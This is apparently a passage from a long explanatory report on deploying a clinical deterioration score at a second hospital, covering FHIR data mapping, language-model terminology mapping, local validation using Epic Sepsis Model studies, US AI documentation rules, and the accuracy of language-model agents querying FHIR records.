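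Language models can recover some information from notes. The Essen team's tool searches a patient's whole record, fills in a form and cites the passage behind each answer. Physicians accepted 96.5% of the 7,326 answers they checked for 99 lymphoma patients, but only 84.3% of dates and 79.8% of tables, such as treatment timelines. Çinar-Koraş and colleagues attribute these errors largely to the need to choose the right event or put events in order. The tool suits a research register that physicians check, but an hourly score would need the same accuracy without a physician reading every answer.

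### What an absent result means

At Hospital A, doctors order a lactate test mainly when they are worried about a patient, so the model may have learned to associate a missing lactate with slightly lower risk. If Hospital B measures lactate on ward analysers that don't send their results to the record system, the value will be missing even for its sickest patients, and the model may give them risk scores that are too low.

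| Why the value is absent | Example | How the tool should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured it | The doctor saw no reason to test lactate | As the model treated untested patients in training |
| The hospital doesn't share it | The ward analyser isn't connected | As unavailable, with a notice on the screen |
| It was normal | Nurses chart consciousness only when it is impaired | As normal, once staff have confirmed the habit |

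Data alone often can't show whether hospitals' records differ because of missing data or different medical practice. In one cohort studied by Marsolo and colleagues, the share of patients with a particular laboratory result ranged from about 3% to 65% across members of a research network, excluding members with none. They could not say how much of the variation came from each cause.

Many standard completeness measures count empty fields in the resources that exist. *Rare Diseases in Hospital Information Systems* points out that such a measure cannot detect a second diagnosis if its whole resource is missing. *Sharing EHR data of patients with rare diseases for research* found that 620 cases were missing from German FHIR data because the source dataset had no field for rare-disease codes, although the hospital had recorded the codes. Some of the other gaps came from mistakes in the mapping.

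A tool can at least show users what it did not receive. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises records, assumes that servers will omit some resources, and it reports the status of each category of data. The deterioration score could do the same by displaying "no lactate available".

### A procedure for mapping

Hospital B can work through the mapping in five steps:

1. **List the inputs.** "Creatinine" is too vague. The entry should give the specimen, the unit, how old a result may be and what the model does when there is none.
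2. **Find each input in the hospital's data.** A nurse and a laboratory scientist can show the developers where they look for it. The developers then compare the screen with the server's reply for a few dozen patients.
3. **Write the mapping down.** For each input, a table should record the local name and code, the standard code, the unit and any conversion, the time field, and the rule for missing values.
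4. **Have a clinician review it.** The reviewer needs to see local names and real values, because a list of codes would make the miscoded chloride look correct.
5. **Compare counts and distributions with Hospital A.** This should cover results per patient per day as well as medians and extremes, separately for each ward and laboratory.

For the score's four inputs, the core of the table might look like this:

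| Input | What the model expects | What Hospital B has | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Years, on the day of the run | Date of birth | Calculate at each run |
| Heart rate | Latest reading checked by a nurse | Checked readings and raw monitor data | Use checked readings only |
| Creatinine | Serum or plasma, mg/dL | 2160-0, but older results have only CREAT-S | Accept both after comparing their values |
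| Lactate | Arterial or venous, mmol/L | Separate codes for each | Accept both if clinicians agree |

The fifth step will turn up differences that are not errors. If Hospital B has a dialysis unit, its creatinine values should be higher than Hospital A's. If Hospital B returns only 0.6 creatinine results per patient per day, compared with 1.0 at Hospital A, the cause may be a missing code or doctors who order fewer tests. The developers can use the comparison to see where to look, but somebody who works at the hospital has to explain what they find.

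### Data quality in working FHIR interfaces

Few studies have tested data from live FHIR interfaces at several hospitals. *Data quality and timeliness analysis for post-vaccination adverse event cases* (Deady, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful, and comes from a pilot for the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers retrieved records from 11 healthcare organisations for 283 patients with suspected vaccine side effects and ran over 300 tests on the data.

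Most fields that the regulator's report form requires passed for every resource, and nearly all the main codes, such as those for diagnoses and laboratory tests, came from the standard lists. The results were much worse where US Core only suggested a list. Every organisation used its own codes for the type of care setting, the injection site and the vaccine route, so a program could not compare them, although a clinician could read the accompanying text. Organisations seem to use standard codes where the rules require them, but mostly not where the codes are only recommended.

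Other gaps were unrelated to coding. Vaccine lot numbers were present for doses the organisation had given but often missing for doses that patients reported. The pilot also failed to retrieve records for 75 more patients, mostly because their details matched several records or none. Some addresses were missing because the exchange network that passed on the data limited how many references it followed. A developer who finds a gap should therefore check the tool's own pipeline before blaming the hospital.

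All 11 organisations had volunteered and all used Epic, so the results may be better than the average hospital's and give no evidence about other vendors. Deady and colleagues saw no obvious link between data quality and which release of Epic's software an organisation used. The three centres in Marsolo and colleagues' study also used Epic, but each had its own coding errors, so sharing a vendor doesn't make two hospitals' data the same.

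Direct comparisons between vendors are scarce. In Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson's data, the three largest sources used the preferred unit for 78.5%, 71.4% and 63.3% of results, but the paper doesn't name the sources, and differences in their mix of clinics and tests may explain part of the gap. A shared record system helps most when hospitals also share their local codes. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* reports exact matches for over 94% of diagnoses in two hospital networks, probably because shared record systems let the tool reuse existing mappings in most cases.

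### Language models as mapping tools

Writing the mapping table takes time, but a language model can produce a first draft. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability*, tested a tool that translates a test's name into English if necessary, retrieves similar LOINC entries and has a language model choose among them. With DeepSeek-V3, the tool chose the correct code for 90% of test names both at a Chinese hospital and in a US database. Without the rest of the tool, the same model gave the correct code for 22% and 8% of names, respectively.

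Wu and colleagues got the 90% accuracy with the choice limited to 1,487 codes for common tests. Accuracy fell to about 40% when they offered the full LOINC list. The figure also depends on what counts as correct. Two trained annotators agreed on only 63.4% of the mappings, mostly because of fine distinctions between specimens, and a senior doctor settled the rest. On the Chinese data, the tool did better on rare tests (93%) than on common ones (85%), perhaps because a common test such as potassium has several nearly identical codes.

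Many of the tool's errors were small, such as choosing plasma instead of whole blood, but others gave the code for a different test. For example, the tool translated the Chinese for "mucus threads in urine" as a protein disorder and chose the code for urine protein. Its automatic check would not catch this mistake, because it confirms only that a code exists and has the right format.

A mapping that Wu and colleagues count as correct could still cause the deterioration score to miss a result. Their tool maps "creatinine in blood" to 38483-4, the code for whole blood. But laboratories often write "blood" when they mean serum, and then the right code would be 2160-0, which the score searches for.

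Choosing the right FHIR field is a separate task. Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data*, asked two models to find the place in FHIR for 65 fields from a US hospital database. GPT-4o averaged 80.6% with its best prompt, and Llama 3.3 averaged 69.5%. The marking was generous, since a model could suggest three places and needed only one to be right. In most errors, the model found the right resource but the wrong field within it, as it would if it confused the end of a hospital stay with its start.

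Fuller documentation made a large difference. In a harder version of the test, without the original tables, GPT-4o scored 64% with the database's own short field descriptions and 76% with fuller ones written by a language model. A hospital that explains its fields well will get better mappings from both people and models.

These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. But the label "CREAT" alone doesn't indicate whether the laboratory measured serum or whole blood, so even with a better model, someone has to supply that fact or give the model access to a document that contains it.

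Reported accuracy can also leave out the hardest cases. *Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline* excludes from its score mappings with several reasonable answers, because the right choice depends on the research question. This is a fair way to measure accuracy, but a hospital can't exclude those cases from its own data.

The SNOMED CT mapping tool cut mapping time by roughly 75%, and its top five suggestions included the right code for about 93% of diagnoses and surgical procedures. People still had to map 70% of the cases by hand. A list of five suggestions helps a reviewer, but a pipeline that automatically takes the first would ignore the other four.

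For the deterioration score, people can check every mapping in an afternoon, so a language model saves little time. For a tool that reads thousands of fields, reviewers should start with the most frequent fields and those that affect the output most. They should see each proposed code beside the local name, the unit, the specimen and a sample of values, and they need to be able to reject every suggestion. The comparison of distributions is still necessary, whether a person or a model wrote the mapping.

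### Whether AI translation makes shared standards unnecessary

If a language model can translate any hospital's data into the form a tool needs, hospitals might not have to agree on a shared form. Ionescu and colleagues make a moderate version of this argument. They want a layer that does not depend on any one standard, in which language models and networks of linked concepts match data by meaning. Their strongest point is that another standard cannot undo the fragmentation that existing ones have left. AI translation would also let hospitals with poor coding start using a tool without first recoding years of results.

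But the experiments so far rely on shared standards. Wu and colleagues' tool needs LOINC as its target, and its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the step that retrieves candidate codes. Riquelme-Tornel and colleagues had their models choose from FHIR definitions they supplied. Ionescu and colleagues themselves want clinical vocabularies to limit the models' answers and practitioners to keep control of the results.

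A shared standard also leaves fewer mappings to check. Translating directly between 100 hospitals and 50 tools could require 5,000 mappings. Mapping each hospital and each tool to one standard would require 150.

The harder problem for AI translation is information that the model never receives. A model can convert a creatinine result of 106 µmol/L into 1.2 mg/dL, but if it receives only the number 106, any conversion is a guess. It also cannot supply a lactate result that the ward analyser never sent. The laboratory knows the unit and the specimen, and a standard can require it to include them with the result.

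A capable AI agent could close part of this gap by reading the laboratory's manual, comparing distributions and asking staff about what it can't explain. A human team follows much the same procedure, but the agent could do it far more cheaply. That would weaken the case for writing ever more detailed profiles, but not the case for requiring a code, a unit and a time with every result.

For a score that runs every hour, a hospital should use the model to draft the mapping table, review it, and then run it as ordinary code. If the model did the mapping each hour instead, it could translate the same creatinine result one way at 7 o'clock and another way at 8.

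## Testing the model on the new hospital's patients

Hospital B has now connected the deterioration score and mapped its four inputs, and the score runs every hour. This shows that the tool works with the hospital's software, but not that it predicts well for the hospital's patients. The score can receive every creatinine result through FHIR with the right code, unit and time and still predict poorly because Hospital B's patients are sicker than Hospital A's, or because its doctors act sooner. To find out how well the score predicts, the hospital needs to measure its performance on data from the hospital's own patients, which is called *local validation*.

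### FHIR records from two hospitals

*Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018) was an early and influential study of prediction from FHIR data. The researchers converted the records of 216,221 adult hospitalisations at two US academic centres, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and University of Chicago Medicine, into FHIR resources in chronological order. Neural networks then read each patient's whole record up to the moment of prediction, which at admission meant about 138,000 pieces of data on average.

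At 24 hours after admission, the neural networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.95 at UCSF and 0.93 in Chicago. A conventional score with 28 inputs, including heart rate, creatinine and lactate, reached 0.85 and 0.86. Clinicians would have had to check 7 or 8 patients flagged by the neural networks to find one who would die, compared with 14 or 15 flagged by the conventional score.

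According to the methods section, the researchers treated the San Francisco and Chicago hospitals as separate datasets, tested the models on a random tenth of the patients, and reported each hospital's results separately. They report no test of one hospital's model at the other, and they list how to move a model between hospitals as a topic for future research. The abstract describes accurate predictions "from multiple centers without site-specific data harmonization", which a reader could mistake for a claim that a model trained in San Francisco also worked in Chicago.

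Rajkomar and colleagues also state that the FHIR format "does not ensure semantic consistency". They left each hospital's local codes as they were, so each network learned what those codes predicted at that hospital. If UCSF had labelled creatinine CREAT-S and Chicago had labelled it CR-SER, a network trained on the first label would have learned nothing about the second. The study showed that one training method works at two hospitals, which saves a lot of work choosing and cleaning variables, but it did not show that a model trained at one hospital works at another.

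### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's sepsis model shows how much a model's accuracy can vary even among hospitals that use the same vendor's record system. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Epic released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospitalisations. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

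Epic disputed the findings, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as a weakness, because they made up only 7% of the patients with sepsis.

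Epic's point about the threshold is only partly convincing. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed even more patients with sepsis, and its AUROC would have been the same. If every hospital has to tune the model first, a hospital can't use Epic's own figures to predict how the model will perform without tuning.

The researchers changed the definition of sepsis as well as the hospital, so the fall to 0.63 doesn't measure the effect of changing hospitals alone. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of the illness to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic's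 analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition.

Tests of the same model at several hospitals give clearer evidence. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on a test covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for AUROCs from outside tests, and 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's tools and found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, TechTarget reports. Epic's Deterioration Index, the tool closest to Hospital A's score, did better at 0.79.

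#### Version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of algorithm, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 encounters:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
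| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (0–100) that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than the first version at all four health systems, where the first version's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the health systems could not have shared a threshold. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have found fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

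All four systems had trained version 2 on their own data, so Wong and colleagues can't say how it performs without local training. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from that training and how much from the new algorithm.

Some of the variation came from differences in how fast hospitals can get a blood count. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet, so the researchers had to exclude them. In practice, such patients would have had no reliable score before sepsis began.

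### What counts as a correct prediction

The same predictions can look better or worse depending on how researchers define the outcome. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 against three common definitions of sepsis at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts and New Hampshire. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition based on a Medicare quality measure, 0.89 with the main research definition and 0.85 with the CDC's. The choice of definition alone made nearly as much difference as the choice of health system in the table above.

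The deterioration score has a similar problem, because its outcome is death or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. If Hospital B has few intensive care beds, patients whom Hospital A would have moved may stay on an ordinary ward. Some alerts would then count as false even though the patients were deteriorating. Even if both hospitals' FHIR servers record transfers in the same way, the data would not show that the hospitals have different rules for transferring patients.

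A model's predictions can also depend on what doctors already suspect. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it sometimes raised its estimate because a doctor had already begun treating an infection. Such an alert may be correct, but it comes too late to be useful.

Lactate orders raise the same concern. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, version 2's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues used a different method and found a drop of at most 0.02. Because these results differ and the deterioration score uses lactate as an input, Hospital B should run this check itself. If the score identifies only patients whose doctors have already ordered a lactate test, nurses will gain little from it.

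### Moving the training method instead of the model

Some developers avoid part of the problem by training a new model at each hospital. *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2021) describes software that a hospital can run itself. Each hospital extracts its data into tables with fixed names and columns. The software then prepares the data, trains and tests the models, and checks whether they are good enough to use. At four German hospitals, the average AUROC at admission was 0.82 for delirium, 0.88 for sepsis and 0.85 for acute kidney injury.

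The hospitals had to use the same table structure, but not the same laboratory codes. The software also converts each laboratory result to "low", "normal" or "high", based on its reference range. A creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL at Hospital A and 106 µmol/L at Hospital C would both become "normal", so the difference in units would no longer matter. But the conversion loses detail, because 1.4 and 6.4 mg/dL both become "high". It also needs reference ranges, which a certified server might not provide.

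Training locally takes a lot of data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters to train version 2 of the sepsis model, and a small hospital may have far fewer. Local training can also hide mapping errors. If a laboratory has labelled some chloride results as creatinine, the new model will learn from the mixture and may score well in testing. Its predictions could get worse when somebody corrects the codes.

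For a finished model, shared codes matter more. Sun and colleagues expect a model to lose accuracy at a new hospital because the data differ, and to lose more if the hospitals use different laboratory codes. The loss is likely to be most serious for models that read the whole record. The deterioration score has only four inputs, while the networks in the 2018 study had tens of thousands of possible predictors. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that models of this kind rely on many small details specific to one record system.

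However, finished models can do well at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Wong and colleagues cite this test and say that Epic's version 2 generally had lower AUROCs, even though the four health systems in their study had trained it locally. The comparison may favour Sepsis Watch, because sepsis seems easier to predict in emergency patients. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

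### A procedure for local validation

#### Read the documentation and fix the criteria

Hospital B should start with the developers' documentation, which should state the outcome the score predicts, the patients used for training, the units of each input, the treatment of missing values and the results of earlier tests. If Hospital A trained the score only on medical patients, Hospital B should check its performance on surgical patients especially closely.

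Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should then write down what would be good enough. People who have spent months connecting a tool will find it hard to reject, and given enough measures, they can usually find one that looks good. Dutta and colleagues set two of their targets in advance. At one threshold the model had to find at least 80% of sepsis cases, and at another at least 15% of its alerts had to be correct.

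#### Test on past patients

Next, the hospital exports a year of past records and calculates the score as it would have been at the time, using only results the laboratory had already released. Someone should also read a sample of records to confirm that the computer identified the outcomes correctly, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 records.

An hourly score can be tested in two ways, and the results can differ greatly. A *patient-level* test checks whether a patient's score ever crossed the threshold before the outcome. A *prediction-level* test treats every score as a separate prediction and checks whether the outcome followed within a set time. At Michigan, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 and a positive predictive value of 13% in the patient-level test, but 0.75 and 2% in the prediction-level test for sepsis within four hours. A developer could accurately quote either pair of figures,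 so Hospital B needs to know which test produced them.

The number of patients who had the outcome determines how precise the results are. If the score finds 24 of 30 deteriorating patients, its sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. If it finds 240 of 300, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%.

#### Check the probabilities

To check calibration, the hospital groups patients by predicted risk and counts how many in each group deteriorated. Suppose the score predicts an average risk of 8% on Hospital B's surgical wards, but only 3% of patients deteriorate. The developers can correct this without retraining the model by multiplying the odds of every prediction by a constant, here about 0.36. A predicted risk of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) then becomes about 8%.

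The hospital could get the same alerts by leaving the predictions alone and raising the alert threshold from 10% to 24%. But anyone who opened the chart would still see a risk that was far too high, so correcting the probabilities is better.

Some models produce scores that aren't probabilities. Version 2 of the sepsis model, for example, gives a score from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was only 9.

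#### Look at separate groups of patients

An average over all patients can hide poor performance where the tool matters most. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. These patients are fairly easy to rank below those with sepsis, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Hospital B should therefore test the deterioration score only on the ward patients it will be used for.

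The hospital should also compare results by sex, age and ethnic group. In Dutta and colleagues' results, the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients, so the model was not worse at ranking Black patients. Such a comparison can still miss bias in the outcome the model predicts. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites an algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A test of how well it predicted costs could have missed this, because costs were a poor measure of need.

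#### Reset the threshold

Suppose that, at the 10% threshold, the score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% throughout Hospital B. On the medical wards 8% of patients deteriorate, and on the surgical wards 3% do. The positive predictive value depends on all three numbers:

`PPV = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))`

For the medical wards this gives 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.138), or about 32%. The table shows the results per 1,000 patients, each scored once. The last row shows what might happen if the hospital raised the threshold on the surgical wards to 24%.

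| Wards and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 10% | 80% | 85% | 64 | 138 | 32% |
| Surgical, 10% | 80% | 85% | 24 | 146 | 14% |
| Surgical, 24% | 60% | 95% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

At the same threshold, a surgical nurse would respond to about seven alerts to find one deteriorating patient, and a medical nurse to about three. The higher threshold removes two-thirds of the false alerts on the surgical wards, but the score then misses 12 deteriorating patients instead of 6. Clinicians have to decide whether that is acceptable, which depends partly on the response each alert requires, since a quick look at the patient takes much less work than a call to the emergency team.

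Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, which greatly reduced the total number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

#### Run the score silently

*Silent running* means running the tool on live data without showing its output to clinicians. It can reveal faults that a test on past records would miss, such as results that arrive late or runs that fail at night. The developers should compare each live score with one recalculated later from the same patient's record. If the two differ, a laboratory may have corrected a result, or the tool may have calculated the live score before a value arrived.

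Silent running also measures accuracy with less bias than a test after launch. Once nurses see the alerts, they may treat a patient early enough to prevent a move to intensive care, and the alert will then count as false. For sepsis, alerts can instead make the model look more accurate, because they can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which form part of the research definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. Their four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care, so they could not run both versions silently.

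A few weeks may be enough to find faults in the connection, but measuring accuracy takes longer. If Hospital B's surgical wards treat 1,000 patients a month and 3% deteriorate, the hospital will need ten months to observe 300 cases. Mass General Brigham's silent run lasted five and a half months across nine hospitals. Hospital B can base most of its accuracy estimate on past data and use the silent run to check that live results are consistent with that estimate.

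#### Decide

Suppose Hospital B set four criteria at the start, and the silent run gave these results after the developers corrected the surgical probabilities. For the surgical wards, the table uses the threshold equivalent to 24% on the original scale.

| Criterion | Medical wards | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of at least 75% | 80%, pass | 60%, fail |
| Positive predictive value of at least 25% | 32%, pass | 27%, pass |
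| Average predicted risk within a fifth of the observed rate | Pass | Pass |
| At least 99% of hourly runs completed | Pass | Pass |

At the original threshold, the score would pass on sensitivity in the surgical wards but fail on positive predictive value. The hospital should therefore launch the score on the medical wards only. The developers could try retraining it for surgical patients, or add an input that matters more after an operation. The hospital also needs to repeat these tests after launch, because accuracy can decline as patients, treatments and software change.

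### How many hospitals test their models

In the 2024 American Hospital Association survey that Chang and colleagues reported, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. Fewer had done either for all or most of their models, so the 82% could include a hospital that tested one model out of ten.

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally. This and the survey's finding can both be true, because the survey asked about hospitals, not particular models. The survey also doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, since a one-off calculation of AUROC would count the same as the full procedure above.

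### The federal rule on AI documentation

Since January 2025, US certification rules have required vendors to give users 31 facts, known as *source attributes*, about each predictive tool they supply. According to Nonalgorithmic, these include who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how the developers validated it and how well it performed. HTI-1, the rule that introduced this requirement, also required vendors to manage the tools' risks. A later rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements on 28 December 2026.

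The rule had a large gap from the start. ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* says that it applied to tools a vendor supplied as part of its certified product, whoever built them. *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that it did not cover tools a hospital obtained elsewhere, even if their output appeared in the record system. If Hospital B gets the deterioration score directly from Hospital A, the rule has never required anyone to document the score in this form.

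#### Arguments for and against removing it

When ONC proposed the change, it said that clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information, and that no public evidence showed that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at it. It also said that the expected benefits had not appeared, that other healthcare technology companies did not face the same requirement, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation. The California Department of Justice quotes and disputes these reasons.

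This was a change from December 2024, when ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* advised clinicians to tell their managers and vendors, "show me the source attributes!"

*Nonalgorithmic* reports that most of the public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers of the documentation had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software, not clinicians at the bedside. A hospital's AI committee could use the documentation to decide what to test before launch, and later to compare the tool's results with what the vendor promised.

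California's main evidence comes from its own inquiry into hospitals' use of such tools. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was fair and had little insight into how it worked. This shows that hospitals needed more information, but it doesn't show that the rule met that need. The inquiry began in 2022, before the rule took effect. The state also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. This evidence is weaker because the respondents were members of a group that promotes responsible AI.

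ONC's argument about clinicians is probably right, but it doesn't address what committees need. The lack of public evidence means little, because the rule had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, and outsiders can't normally see who opens a page inside a hospital's record system. The argument about unequal treatment is stronger, since many hospitals buy models from companies that the rule did not cover. But ONC could have extended the requirement to those companies, if it had the legal power to do so. Revising the requirement, as California suggested, might also have made the documentation more useful.

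Epic's information sheet for the Epic Sepsis Model reported an AUROC of at least 0.76, so a hospital that relied on it would have expected far better results than Michigan measured. But documentation of how Epic had defined sepsis could have helped a committee see the problem in advance and test the model against a better definition.

Vendors may keep publishing this information voluntarily, but HTI-5 also ends the duty to keep it up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Hospital B should save the documentation for its vendor's existing tools before 28 December. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in purchase contracts and again with every model update. That is good advice for tools from outside companies too, since the federal rule never covered most of them.

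### Which tools medical-device law covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease as a medical device. The Cures Act excludes some decision support software for health professionals, but only if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't analyse medical images or signals. Software that looks for tumours on X-rays is therefore a device. A warning that ibuprofen can harm failing kidneys is usually excluded, because the doctor can see the creatinine result and the reason for the advice.

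Risk scores are harder to classify, particularly when staff have little time to review how a score arose. Hospital B should ask the deterioration score's developers to state its regulatory status in writing. The rules for language-model tools may also change. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026 and asked for comments.

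Many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside FDA review. According to Nonalgorithmic, the main federal safeguard left for these tools is the rule against discrimination in patient care. That rule does not require anyone to measure how many deteriorating patients a score misses. Tools that the FDA has cleared still need local validation, because the developer's evidence may come from hospitals whose patients differ from Hospital B's.

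## Language-model agents that read and write through FHIR

A language-model agent chooses its own queries, whereas the deterioration score sends the same few every hour. A doctor asks a question in ordinary words, and the agent decides which resources to search, reads the replies, follows references from one resource to another and searches again until it has an answer. Some agents can also create orders, notes and appointments.

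This freedom can help an agent cope with differences between hospitals that a fixed tool couldn't handle. If a search by LOINC code finds no creatinine results, an agent can list all the laboratory results and find the ones labelled CREAT-S. But the same freedom makes the agent harder to test, because nobody can check in advance every query it might write. The score has only four mappings, which people can check in an afternoon.

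### One question and the calls it needs

In an invented example, a doctor at Hospital B asks an agent whether patient 8213 received ibuprofen during the last completed hospital stay, and whether the patient's creatinine rose afterwards. A nurse gave ibuprofen on 4 September, and creatinine rose from 1.0 to 1.9 mg/dL by 8 September. The agent needs six calls to find this out and can go wrong at each one.

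| Request | Correct use of the reply | Possible mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Encounter?patient=8213&class=IMP&status=finished` | Pick the latest stay, number 77 | Searching for "completed", which is not a status for stays in R4 | "No earlier stay" |
| `MedicationRequest?patient=8213&encounter=77` | Note that each order refers to a separate Medication resource | Looking for the drug's name in the order itself | "Nobody ordered ibuprofen" |
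| `Medication/310` | Read the name, ibuprofen | Taking the order as proof that the patient had the drug | "Received ibuprofen", even if nurses withheld every dose |
| `MedicationAdministration?patient=8213&context=77` | Confirm the dose on 4 September | Treating a refused request as an empty reply | "Ordered but never given" |
| `Observation?patient=8213&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-09-03&date=le2026-09-09` | Read ten results and see that there is another page | Stopping after the first page, which ends on 6 September | "Creatinine stayed at 1.0" |
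| The link to the next page | Read four more results and discard one marked entered-in-error | Ignoring the status | "Creatinine rose to 7.1" |

A strict server might reject the first mistaken search, but most of the other mistakes produce no error message. The doctor gets a fluent answer and cannot tell from it that there is a second page of results.

The fourth call may not be possible at every hospital, because US certification does not require the interface to supply records of the doses nurses gave. Where it isn't possible, the agent should answer that a doctor ordered ibuprofen but that it cannot tell whether the patient took it.

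In published tests, agents have missed data that was in the patient's record. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to find a patient's first respiratory rate below 23 on a particular day. It searched for LOINC code 9279-1, found nothing and answered that no such observation existed. The server had one under the source hospital's own code, 220210. Another agent reported no prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach drug, because the drug's name was in a Medication resource that the agent never opened. In a run published in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked for up to 20 diagnoses and got 20, then later raised the limit and got 47.

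### Answering questions from a record

FHIR-AgentBench tests only reading. Its 2,931 questions originally came from clinicians, and the answers are in the records of real patients from MIMIC-IV, a public research database from a Boston hospital. An average record, written as FHIR text, is about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) long. That was too much for the models to read at once, so the agents had to search.

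About 24% of the questions have no matching data, so the right answer is "none" or zero. An agent that always answered "nothing found" would score about 24%.

The best agent in 2025 used OpenAI's o4-mini and answered 50% of questions correctly. It could make several rounds of calls and write short programs to sort and count the results. Three other models scored between 44% and 47% with the same set-up, while o4-mini scored 20% without the programs, so the software around the model mattered more than the choice of model.

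Lee and colleagues found that agents often searched the wrong type of resource. One looked for measurements of a patient's ostomy output among Procedures and answered 0, when there were 68 among the Observations. Others wrote searches that were too narrow, did not follow references to medications, or counted every visit as a hospital stay.

#### Training an agent by trial and error

In 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* reported a large gain on the same benchmark. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The model attempted each training question eight times, and a second model marked each attempt right or wrong. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the steps from its successful attempts.

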